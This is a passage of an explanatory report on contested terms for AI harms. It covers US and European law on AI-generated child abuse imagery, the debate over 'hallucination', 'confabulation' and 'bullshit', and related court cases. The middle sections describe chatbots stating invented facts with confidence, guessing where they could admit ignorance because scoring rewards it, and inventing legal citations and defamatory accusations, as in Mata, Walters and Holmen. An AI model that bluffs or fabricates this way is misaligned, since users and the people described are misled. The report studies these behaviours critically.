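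The other ground is obscenity, which requires no victim. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if an average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, if it depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. But *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects people who merely possess obscene material at home, so the classification decides whether police can charge someone for a private collection.

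In 1996 Congress widened "child pornography" to include computer-generated images that appear to show a minor. The Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade group, sued, and the Supreme Court struck the provision down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The provision covered images that were not obscene, so the government had to rely on *Ferber*, which did not apply because making the images involved no children.

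The government had offered four other justifications. It argued that offenders could use the images to seduce children, but the Court answered that a government can't ban speech fit for adults because it may reach a child. The government also argued that the images would whet offenders' appetites, but the Court found that it had shown only a remote connection between the images and later abuse. The third argument was that a ban would shrink the market for real pictures. The Court found this implausible, since few people would risk prosecution for abusing children if fictional images sold equally well. Finally, the government said that fakes would make real cases harder to prove, and the Court replied that a government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech. The Court did not rule on a separate clause on altered pictures of real children, which it considered closer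 to *Ferber*.

Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which used both grounds. It created an offence, 18 U.S.C. 1466A, for obscene depictions of minors, including drawings, even if the minor does not exist. For computer images, it also narrowed the definition of "child pornography" to those "indistinguishable from" images of a real minor, a phrase that reappeared in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A defendant charged under that definition can generally avoid conviction by proving that no actual child was involved.

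| Image | Ground for a ban | Distribution | Possession at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real child | Harm to the child | Punishable | Punishable (*Osborne*) |
| Altered picture of a real child | Harm to the child | Punishable under federal law | Punishable under federal law; the Supreme Court has not ruled |
| No real child, obscene | Obscenity | Punishable | Protected, according to the Seventh Circuit |
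| No real child, not obscene | None | Protected (*Free Speech Coalition*) | Protected |

### United States v. Anderegg

The third row of the table comes from the case of Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer. Prosecutors accuse him of using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of children, keeping them at home and sending some to a minor. They conceded that the images showed no real child, so they charged him with the obscenity offence. A district judge dismissed the possession charge but kept those for production, distribution and transfer to a minor. On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit agreed.

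In the full opinion, which the legal site Law.co published as *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the judges first asked whether *Stanley* covered the case. The government argued that it did not, because Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the software from the internet. The judges answered that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* protected only obscene material about adults, but the judges held that the ruling depended on where the material was, not on what it showed.

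They then asked whether obscene images of imaginary children were enough like pictures of real ones to fall under *Osborne*. The government argued that offenders could use the images for grooming, that the images would make abuse seem normal, that a ban would shrink the market for real pictures, and that investigators could no longer tell real from fake. The Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002. It had left room for the government to show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between such images and abuse, but the government mostly repeated its old claims.

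The judges also looked briefly at the research and found it inconclusive. In a 2021 study, the US Sentencing Commission found that 43.9% of people convicted of possessing child pornography had also engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence. That figure can't show that the pictures caused the conduct, and the Commission reported in 2012 that, according to most social science research, viewing such material does not by itself cause people to commit sex offences.

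Judge Lee, who wrote the opinion, also wrote a concurrence, joined by Judge Kolar, that asks the Supreme Court for guidance and raises an argument the government had not made. Researchers found hundreds of real abuse images in a major dataset for training image generators. If demand for AI images increases demand for real ones to train on, the AI images have real victims, and the reasoning in *Osborne* could apply. *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), a response from the child-protection group PACT, makes a similar point.

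The argument is much stronger against someone who deliberately trains a model on abuse images than against someone who uses a general model whose makers collected a few by accident. In the second case, the user's request didn't cause anybody to make or seek a new picture of a real child. The judges thought the record in Anderegg's case contained too little to decide the matter.

The ruling binds federal courts in only three states, and Anderegg still faces the other charges. Two commentators at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, have called on the Supreme Court to act. In September, Lyons (2026) argued in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* that AI at least warrants a fresh look at the Court's 2002 reasoning. In November, Calvert (2026) asked the Court in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI* to clarify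 the law on both obscenity and child pornography.

A similar charge can succeed when it concerns more than keeping images at home. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images. It held that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, whether the children depicted are real or fictional. The two rulings don't conflict, because *Stanley* gives no right to receive obscene material. In March, Seaton's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to hear his case (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*).

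Prosecutors are therefore using obscenity law, a very old category, against a new kind of image. Federal obscenity cases against makers of adult material have almost disappeared, and *The Myth Revisited* (Kinsley, 2026) reports that federal authorities now use obscenity statutes mainly alongside child pornography charges. The distinction between obscenity and child pornography decided Anderegg's appeal, which would have had the same outcome if the judges had never used the term "CSAM".

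### Arguments for and against one name for both

The case for calling synthetic images abuse material is clearest when they depict a known survivor. Someone who makes new images of a woman from old pictures of her abuse harms a real person, who may have to live with both sets in circulation. American law can already cover the new images through its clause on altered pictures of identifiable minors. The harm to her is a good reason to call those images abuse material, but it is not a reason to extend the name to images that depict no real person.

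The burden on investigators is a better argument for a broad term. Analysts may spend time searching for a child who does not exist, or dismiss a picture of a real victim as synthetic. Offenders also have a reason to disguise real pictures as fakes. NCMEC already received roughly 36.2 million reports in 2023, according to *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). A moderator who can't tell whether a picture is real should report it, and a single name for real and synthetic images makes that instruction simple.

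But police who receive the report have to find out quickly which pictures show a child who may still be in danger, and a label that treats all of them alike doesn't help. Greijer and Doek deal with this by making "AI generated child sexual abuse material" a subcategory.

The argument that won people over to the new name is strong for photographs but doesn't fit every image the name is used for. RAINN, an American group that works against sexual violence, adopted CSAM on the ground that every explicit picture of a child is evidence that somebody abused that child. But the guidelines' entry also covers cartoons and some hand-made drawings, which are not evidence of any assault. The image in Seaton's petition is a cartoon that, according to his lawyers, involves no "real or real looking person". Someone could want to ban it and still think "abuse material" is the wrong name for it. If people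 come to associate the term with drawings, it may lose some of its force when it refers to a photograph of a child.

### Possession for "personal use" in Europe

European legislators have had the same argument about possession, without a ruling like *Stanley* to settle it. The EU's 2011 directive covers realistic images of children even if no real child appears in them. But it lets member states exempt people who make such images and keep them solely for private use, as long as they used no real child pornography to make them and there is no risk of the images spreading.

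AI makes both conditions hard to apply. A user may not know whether the developer trained the model on abuse images, and a file on an internet-connected computer always carries some risk of spreading. When governments and the European Parliament negotiated the revised directive, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British charity that runs a hotline for reports of this material, opposed any exception for "personal use". Defenders of such an exception can argue that the criminal law should not punish a person for a private image that has no victim, which is close to the reasoning in *Stanley*.

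The two sides reached a provisional deal on 22 June 2026. According to the IWF (2026), the directive makes it a crime to possess AI-generated abuse material or manuals for abuse. It also requires every member state to criminalise designing, adapting or supplying AI systems built specifically to make abuse material, a criminal counterpart to the AI Act's ban. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) adds that victims will have longer to bring cases. ECLAG (2026), a coalition of child-protection groups, called the agreement a landmark. Lenaers (2026), the Dutch MEP who led the negotiations for Parliament, presented it in *A turning point for protecting Europe's children online* as closing legal gaps. Both institutions still had to approve the deal formally, according to The Brussels Times' *EU confronts abuse with AI-focused law updates, extended justice timelines*.

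Germany had reached much of this result under the old name. Section 184b of its criminal code still refers to "child pornographic content". Distributing such content is a crime even if it is fictional, but possessing it is a crime only if it reproduces an actual or realistic event. Possessing a photorealistic image made by AI is therefore a crime, while possessing a drawing or a story is not. Someone in Munich could go to prison for keeping images that people in Chicago have a constitutional right to keep, even though the German code says "pornographic" and judges in Chicago say "abuse". The difference comes from the US Constitution and the cases on it. Within the EU, too, the stricter position on possession came from changing the text of the exemption, which negotiators could have done without renaming anything.

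### What platforms report and hotlines count

In the United States, online platforms that learn of an apparent child pornography offence must report it to NCMEC. The duty covers offences based on the statutory definition in section 2256, so a platform must report an AI image that an ordinary viewer would think shows a real child. It does not cover the obscenity offence in section 1466A, so a platform may report an obscene cartoon but does not have to. A company that based its policy on the 2025 guidelines would report much more than the law requires, because their definition includes drawings.

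The case against Anderegg began in October 2023, when Meta, which owns Instagram, reported to NCMEC images that a user had sent to a minor and noted that at least one appeared to be computer-generated. Meta could report the image without deciding whether the law would class it as obscenity or child pornography. That distinction became important only in court.

European platforms have had less certainty. A temporary EU rule allowed them to search voluntarily for abuse material, and in March 2026 the IWF warned that the rule was about to expire because negotiations had stalled. Legislators were close to agreeing on tougher offences but were struggling to agree on whether companies could look for the evidence. Both sides in that dispute use the term "child sexual abuse material", but they still disagreed about the safeguard.

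IWF analysts found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, a more than 260-fold increase. They count material they judge illegal under UK law, drawn from reports by the public and companies and from their own searches, so the total depends partly on where they look. The multiple is also large because the 2024 count was so small. Reports of realistic AI imagery of all kinds, a larger category, rose by 154% over the same year. That is probably a better guide to the general trend, while the rise in videos mainly reflects how quickly the tools for making video improved.

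The change of name can't explain either rise. UK law has covered "pseudo-photographs", meaning images that appear to be photographs, since the 1990s, so the IWF did not need a new definition to count realistic AI videos. American and German law would also cover videos this realistic. The name would make more difference to a count of cartoons, because an analyst who took "abuse material" literally would leave out cartoons that the guidelines include.

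## "Hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit"

The names in the earlier sections mostly describe pictures that somebody wanted to make, but usually neither the user nor the company that built a chatbot wants it to make a false statement. The common word for such a statement is "hallucination". Doctors, philosophers and engineers have all objected to the word, but they want different replacements because they object to different things.

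### From sharper faces to false sentences

In AI, "hallucination" first described something useful. In 2000 the computer vision researchers Baker and Kanade used the word for software designed to sharpen low-resolution pictures by inventing plausible detail.

*AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) describes how "hallucination" came to mean a fault. Image captioning researchers began to use the word when software described objects that were not in the picture. In 2017, machine translation researchers noticed a similar problem, in which a system wrote a fluent sentence unrelated to the original.

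*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) explains the choice of word. A hallucination is "an unreal perception that feels real", and faulty text also seems fluent and well grounded until somebody checks it. The survey's standard definition covers content that is nonsensical or "unfaithful to the provided source content". This definition suits summarising software, which always has a source. If a summary of a news article adds the subject's correct birthplace, which the article didn't mention, the addition counts as a hallucination even though it is true. A chatbot answering from its training has no such source, so people began to use the word for plausible but false statements.

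Accounts differ on who popularized the word "hallucination". AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?* relays a claim that Kevin Roose did, a *New York Times* reporter who wrote about Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023. Usama Fayyad, who directs an AI institute at Northeastern University, credits Google's response to the launch of ChatGPT. Neither can have coined the term, since the survey came out a year before Roose's article.

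Maleki and colleagues searched 14 databases for papers published between 2013 and October 2023 and found 333 that defined "hallucination" in AI. Hardly any papers outside computer science defined it before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The definitions had no agreed core, and some contradicted each other. In 2026, *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* still found no universally accepted definition.

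### Whether the word misdescribes the machine

A person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there. The psychiatrist Søren Østergaard called "hallucination" a misnomer in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* because a language model has no senses and its errors come from its data and prompts. The survey also compares the model to a patient, but the false statement "feels real" to the reader, not the model.

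Many clinicians prefer "confabulation", the neuropsychological term for filling gaps with false content without intent to deceive. *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (Smith, Greaves and Panch, 2023) argued that a more accurate metaphor would help academics and the public understand the technology. *Borrowing Carefully* (Vannacci, 2026), a letter to *NEJM AI*, argues that "hallucination" wrongly locates the error in perception. The letter also separates ordinary from delusional confabulation, a distinction meant to help in clinics. A made-up reference in a medical answer is a good example of confabulation because it is a plausible statement that fills a gap.

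The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also uses "confabulation". Its 2024 profile of generative AI risks, AI 600-1, applies the term to confidently stated false content that may mislead users, and treats "hallucinations" and "fabrications" as colloquial names for it. The profile has a separate category, "information integrity", for the spread of false content. Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, present the profile as a companion to a voluntary framework, so companies are not required to use the category.

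The best objection to "confabulation" is that researchers already use it more narrowly than NIST does. Farquhar and colleagues apply it only to answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change when the same question is asked again. NIST's category also includes false answers that a model gives every time. The comparison with patients is also loose, because a patient who confabulates has usually lost a memory, whereas a model may never have had the fact.

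In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) prefer the term "bullshit". They take it from Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished liars, who try to hide the truth, from bullshitters, who are indifferent to it. A language model produces likely text by the same process whether the result is true or false, so they argue that "hallucination" and "confabulation" wrongly suggest that something unusual happens when the answer is false. They also distinguish "soft" bullshit, which only requires indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also requires an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to. They are confident only that ChatGPT produces the soft kind.

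Their argument fits a model that has only learned to imitate text better than it fits a finished chatbot, because companies train models further, partly to make them more accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which this training made models repeat conspiracy theories less often, and others in which a model's internal activations helped predict whether its statements were true. "Indifferent" is a poor description of a system with that much information about truth, even if it often fails to use it. "Bullshit" is also of little use to engineers, because if correct and incorrect answers are equally bullshit, nobody can measure whether a new model produces less of it.

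### Patients and stigma

Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, warned that the word can stigmatise people who experience hallucinations by using their symptom as a name for a machine's failures. This objection would apply even if the metaphor were accurate. Østergaard raised the same concern about schizophrenia in particular. According to AuntMinnie, a researcher named Brender, replying to a letter on the subject, agreed that doctors and scientists should abandon the word.

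"Confabulation" doesn't solve this problem. Maleki and colleagues point out that it is also linked to mental health conditions, as is "delusion", another suggested replacement. People with dementia or certain brain injuries confabulate, so the change might only move the stigma from one group of patients to another. Hatem and colleagues proposed "AI misinformation" instead. That avoids medical language, but most people use "misinformation" for false claims that circulate in public, and a chatbot's mistake may reach a single reader who spots it at once.

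The clinical comparison may also be worth keeping. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* calls the likeness between machine errors and symptoms superficial, but finds a shared process behind it, since people constantly fill in gaps in what they see and remember. It suggests that theories of illness and treatment could help engineers reduce errors, and that psychiatrists could study hallucination-like errors in models in ways that would be impossible in people. The press and company help pages don't need to use the word for these benefits to occur, so clinicians could keep the comparison in research and drop it elsewhere.

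### Who is responsible

The last complaint is that "hallucination" sounds like something that happens to a machine. In Stone's terms, that makes it an accidental story about a product that a company designed, tested and sold. In KevinMD's *AI isn't hallucinating, it's fabricating* (2025), Muhamad, a guest on a medical podcast, insists on "fabrications" because the word reflects the seriousness of the problem. Muhamad cites a study in which 47% of the medical citations an AI produced were fake, and wants users to disclose when they have relied on AI.

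"Fabrication" sounds worse, but people who fabricate evidence normally know they are doing it, so the word attributes to the software an intention that few of its critics believe it has. It may not direct blame to the company either, because the chatbot is the obvious answer to "who fabricated this?"

Fayyad would say "errors". In Northeastern University's *What are AI chatbots actually doing when they 'hallucinate'?*, he explains that models make errors and "we can explain why they make errors". This likens the failure to a fault in a bridge, which engineers are expected to understand. But the word is too broad, since it also covers a chatbot writing a program that won't run, which the programmer notices immediately. People want a separate word for false statements that look true.

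*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of the wrong answers in its tests contained no hedge such as "probably" or "I'm not certain", which made them hard to spot. Hedges were also a weak guide to accuracy, because 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong but so were 40.2% of unhedged ones.

People have used the word "hallucination" and still blamed companies. The Austrian privacy group noyb used it in the headline of a press release accusing OpenAI of breaking the law. The text of the release described "innocent mistakes" that had become "defamatory lies".

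### What the names changed in research

Critics of the word "hallucination" have mostly failed to change how scientists write. A medical review published in November 2026 uses it in its title, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*. The review sorts hallucinations into several types, including invented citations and answers that conflict with the patient's details. It also reports a study that linked more than 64% of the hallucinations it identified to faulty reasoning and the rest to missing knowledge, but cautions that this figure comes from one dataset.

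Any broad name for these errors groups together errors with different causes. A model may invent a stranger's birthday because it never learned the date. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered "2" or "3". The model was not missing a fact. It processes text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters difficult, and a related model that spelled the word out step by step got the answer right. More training data might fix the first error but probably not the second.

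The narrow meaning of "confabulation" shaped one line of research. If confabulations are arbitrary by definition, researchers can look for them by asking a model the same question many times and checking whether the answers agree. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* still used this definition in 2026. The method needs no list of correct answers, so it is easy to use on new subjects. But it misses errors that a model repeats consistently, such as a popular myth it has learned. Both the strength and the weakness come from the definition, which the same researchers could have used under another name, such as "unstable errors".

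Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, kept the word "hallucination" even though they noted that such errors differ fundamentally from human perceptual experience. Their explanation compares a language model to a student in an exam and does not rely on the perceptual metaphor.

### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues begin with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Suppose the model were asked to mark each sentence in a list as valid or invalid. A model that wrote only valid sentences would also be good at marking them, because it could check whether it was likely to write each one. A model that marks badly must therefore also write badly. They proved that, with some correction terms, a model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in marking.

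Some facts, such as people's birthdays, don't follow patterns the way spelling does, so a model can't judge whether they are correct without having seen them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model at this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every birthday in the text is correct. The result applies to models that imitate their training text closely. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no such errors, but it would be useless.

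Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can answer 60 correctly, and a guess on any of the other 40 has a 10% chance of being right. One model responds "I don't know" to those 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets four right and scores 64. It ranks higher despite making 36 false statements, so a company that wants to top the rankings has a reason to prefer it.

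With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, the guessing model would score 64 minus 36, or 28, and the cautious one would still score 60. Kalai and colleagues propose generalizing this by stating a confidence threshold *t* in the test's instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*). That is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so the model gains by answering only when it is more confident than the threshold. The penalty is one point at a threshold of 50% and nine at 90%. At 75% the formula gives three points, although the paper prints two.

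Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine used strict right-or-wrong marking. The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit for admitting uncertainty, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing a false statement. Kalai and colleagues doubt the existing specialized tests for hallucination can outweigh the mainstream tests, and they want to change how the mainstream tests are scored.

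*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) supports the point about scoring and adds another cause. Companies train models on the preferences of human raters, who often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones. A model could therefore learn to bluff even if every published test penalized bluffing. Kalai and colleagues also concede that any fixed threshold is somewhat arbitrary and that the right penalty depends on the use. A wrong drug dose, which can kill, calls for a heavier penalty than a wrong answer in a pub quiz.

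This argument about incentives makes the complaint about responsibility more precise. If companies and test designers reward guessing, some false answers result from choices that people could reverse. The clinical words make that harder to see because they suggest the fault lies in the model, as a disorder lies in a patient. "Bluffing", which Kalai and colleagues use for students, might describe the problem better than the proposed replacements, although it too suggests an intention.

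### What a "hallucination rate" measures

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built a test that scores guessing separately. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its main score, the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. The index rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does neither for refusals, so a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores zero. In the terms Kalai and colleagues use, this matches a penalty of one point per wrong answer and a confidence threshold of 50%.

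The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate". Among the questions a model did not answer correctly, this is the share to which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. A rate of 60% means that the model gave wrong answers to 60% of those questions, not that 60% of all its answers were false.

Other definitions are equally reasonable, and they can reverse the ranking of models. The table shows three invented models that each faced 100 questions.

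| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 30 | 2 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 14 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 8 | 56 | 97 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 60% | 20% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 12% | 14% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 13% | 32% | 33% |
| Omniscience Index | 68 | 16 | 1 |

Model A's answers are the most reliable of the three, but it is by far the worst by Artificial Analysis's definition. Model C looks good by that definition because it hardly ever answers, but a third of the answers it does give are false.

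In mid-2026 the three lowest hallucination rates in a ranking by Artificial Analysis were 1%, 12% and 13%. The 1% belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably declined most of the questions. By contrast, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that when the test launched in November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the Omniscience Index with 13 points because it knew more answers than its rivals, even though it still guessed often. Only four of the 40 models scored above zero.

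The firm's definition is useful for measuring whether a model can recognise the limits of its knowledge. A hospital that has a doctor check every doubtful case might care about that most. A student who takes each answer at face value would find it more useful to know what share of the answers a model gives are false. Readers are likely to think "hallucination rate" means this second measure, so "guessing rate" would be a clearer name for the firm's measure.

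The measure has also begun to affect a mainstream ranking. Raschka reports in *AA Intelligence Index* that version 5.0 of the firm's general index gives a 10% weight to accuracy on the Omniscience test and 5% to the "non-hallucination rate". If those weights are applied as plain percentages to the two models in the exam example, the guessing model gains four points of accuracy, worth 0.4 points on the index, but loses all five points for the non-hallucination rate because it guessed on every question it didn't know. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, but only in one index, and the rest of that index must also reward caution for the incentive to be consistent.

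### Invented cases in court filings

Courts have dealt with false output by applying rules that predate chatbots. The simplest cases involve lawyers who submit invented precedents. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers in a passenger's injury claim against an airline filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Judge Kevin Castel ordered the lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000.

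Castel relied on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which a lawyer who signs a filing vouches for it after a reasonable inquiry. He described the decisions as "non-existent" and "fake", and objected that the lawyers kept standing by them after the court questioned whether they existed. The penalty would have been just as appropriate if a trainee had invented the cases, so it did not depend on what anyone called the software's mistake.

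### Defamation: Walters v. OpenAI

The role of the word is harder to assess in *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which the radio host Mark Walters sued over a false accusation. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist and a friend of Walters, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that a gun-rights group had brought against the attorney general of Washington state. ChatGPT accurately summarized sections of the complaint that Riehl pasted in. He then opened a new chat and pasted in a link. ChatGPT at first replied that it had no access to the internet. After Riehl tried several more times, it produced a summary in which the group accused Walters of embezzling its money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

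Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, sets out three separate grounds:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output for fact, and Riehl did not believe it.
- Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault, either by carelessness or by "actual malice", the stricter standard for public figures, which requires knowledge that a statement is false or reckless disregard of whether it is.
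- Walters admitted that he had suffered no damage.

ChatGPT's warnings to users helped OpenAI on the first ground, but they did not use the word "hallucination". According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), a notice under the text box stated that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Cason's order, as quoted in MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025), also refers to "factually inaccurate information". OpenAI's lawyers introduced the technical word through an expert's report. Their firm, Gibson Dunn, described the notices as warnings about "the risks of hallucination" only afterwards.

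In finding no actual malice, Cason did quote the expert's statement that OpenAI had "gone to great lengths to reduce hallucination". Walters offered no expert to dispute it. The statement would have helped OpenAI just as much with "errors" in place of "hallucination", because the company's effort was what mattered.

Walters also argued that releasing ChatGPT was negligent because OpenAI knew that it would produce falsehoods. Cason rejected this because it would make a company liable for every mistake, however much care it took. The clinical word "hallucination" might help a defendant slightly here. OpenAI's expert said that all major language models can hallucinate and that this is nearly impossible to prevent completely, which makes it sound like a natural property of the technology. A judge who had read the exam argument might ask whether the company had rewarded guessing. But Walters gave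 no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, so nobody raised that question in court.

OpenAI had earlier tried a much broader defence. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* describes how the company suggested that ChatGPT's outputs can never really be factual claims because they are "probabilistic", and relied on terms of use that make users responsible for what they receive. If courts accepted this defence, a company would almost never be liable, whatever people called the falsehood. In a later brief, OpenAI argued more modestly that "the outcome would be the same if it involved a newspaper, book, or blog". The ruling rests on ordinary defamation law, so it does not support the broader defence.

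Commentators disagree about how far the reasoning on warnings should extend. Goldman notes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, there is little left to litigate. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2025) welcomed the ruling for encouraging companies to warn users and reduce errors. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that the warnings will keep their weight as people come to rely on chatbots at work. An English court might well have rejected Walters's claim too, but on different grounds. The Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm, and the statement's only reader did not believe it.

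Riehl's familiarity with ChatGPT's "flat-out fictional" answers counted against Walters. If everybody learns that chatbots "hallucinate", companies can argue that no reasonable reader takes a chatbot's claim about a person as fact. But that argument is weaker if readers don't check the answers, since a reader can know the word and still believe what a chatbot says.

### Data accuracy: the Holmen complaint

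In Europe, the same kind of disclaimer has become evidence against OpenAI. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons. In March 2025, noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority (noyb, 2025).

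The complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires personal data to be accurate and obliges organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. The word "hallucination" appears in the complaint's description of the facts but not in its legal argument. noyb quotes OpenAI's statement that output "may not always be accurate" and treats it as an admission that ChatGPT cannot comply with the law. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that a company can't avoid a legal duty by announcing that it doesn't meet it.

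Holmen's legal position is better than Walters's. Under the accuracy rule, he does not have to prove malice, a damaged reputation, or that any reader believed the story. The rule protects him even though he may have been the only person who saw it. The difference comes from how the harm is classified, since privacy law regulates what a company does with data about a person, while defamation law regulates what other people come to believe.

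OpenAI may still have the defence that it took "every reasonable step". It has since given ChatGPT web search, and noyb accepts that the chatbot no longer repeats the story about Holmen. noyb wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and suggests a fine. Deletion is difficult because the model does not store a sentence about Holmen to remove. In response to an earlier noyb complaint about a public figure's wrong date of birth, OpenAI said that it could block the data for certain prompts but not correct it. The theory about rare facts explains why such errors are common, but a regulator would still have to decide what counts as a reasonable step.

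Norway's authority handed the lead role to Ireland's Data Protection Commission in 2025. In early 2026 noyb still listed the case as pending, so no regulator has yet decided whether noyb's reading of the accuracy rule is right.

The laws in these three disputes do not define "hallucination" and do not need to. Rule 11 requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry, Georgia's defamation law requires a false statement of fact, and the GDPR requires accuracy. The EU's AI Act defines "deep fake" but not "hallucination", and requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of "accuracy". These older terms cover more than "hallucination". If a chatbot correctly copies someone's previous address from an out-of-date web page, it has invented nothing, but the address is still inaccurate under the GDPR. A company therefore gains nothing by arguing that a mistake was not a hallucination.

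## "Misinformation", "disinformation" and "information integrity"

When Hatem and colleagues proposed "AI misinformation" in 2023 as a kinder name for a chatbot's errors, the word "misinformation" was already the subject of a much larger dispute. Critics of "deepfake" or "hallucination" mostly complain that the word describes the harm badly, but many critics of "misinformation" argue that the word itself does harm, because officials and companies can use it as a respectable reason to suppress opinions they dislike. The US government has sided with these critics since January 2025.

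### From "fake news" to a three-part scheme

During the 2016 US presidential campaign, journalists used "fake news" for invented articles that websites published to earn advertising money, such as a report that the Pope had endorsed Donald Trump. Trump then applied the phrase to news organisations whose coverage he disliked, and politicians in other countries copied him.

Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan proposed a replacement for "fake news" in *Information Disorder*, a 2017 report for the Council of Europe. They refused to use that term because it was too crude for the range of material involved and because politicians had turned it against the press. Their scheme classifies information by whether it is false and whether the person spreading it means to cause harm.

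| | Spread to cause harm | Spread without intent to harm |
|---|---|---|
| False | Disinformation | Misinformation |
| Genuine | Malinformation | No special name |

*Information Disorder*, a 2017 report by Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan, takes its examples from that year's French presidential election. Its example of disinformation is a forged copy of the website of the Belgian newspaper *Le Soir*, with an article alleging that Saudi Arabia was funding Emmanuel Macron. Its example of misinformation is the false rumours people passed on in good faith after a gunman attacked police on the Champs-Élysées. Its example of malinformation is the leak of emails from Macron's campaign just before the vote.

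Official bodies soon adopted "misinformation" and "disinformation". In 2018 a committee of the British House of Commons advised the government to stop using "fake news", and ministers agreed. That year the European Commission defined disinformation as verifiably false or misleading information that people create and spread for economic gain or to deceive the public, and that may cause public harm. This definition keeps Wardle and Derakhshan's word but also covers people who lie only for money.

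### One fake video and several intentions

Suppose a man earns money for each view of his page about extreme weather. After a week of rain, he uses an AI video generator to make a clip of a crack opening in a real dam and posts it as breaking news. A woman who lives below the dam believes it and sends it to her neighbours as a warning. The platform's ranking software then shows the clip to thousands of strangers because people tend to watch it to the end.

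The woman is spreading misinformation under any definition. The man knows the clip is false, but he wants money and does not care whether anybody panics. The 2017 scheme classes false content spread without intent to harm as misinformation, which puts him in the same category as the frightened woman. He is spreading disinformation under the Commission's definition and under the common usage based on intent to deceive. The platform has no intention about the dam, and the 2017 scheme has no word for its part in spreading the clip, or for what a chatbot does when it finds the clip online and tells a user that the dam is failing.

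Wardle and Derakhshan recognised that the person who creates a message may differ from the people who distribute it, so a platform's software can't tell from the file whether it is misinformation or disinformation. It can at most establish that the clip is synthetic. Intent is a sensible basis for decisions about accounts, such as cutting off the man's income while leaving the woman alone, but a poor one for deciding whether to label or remove the video, which is equally dangerous whoever posts it.

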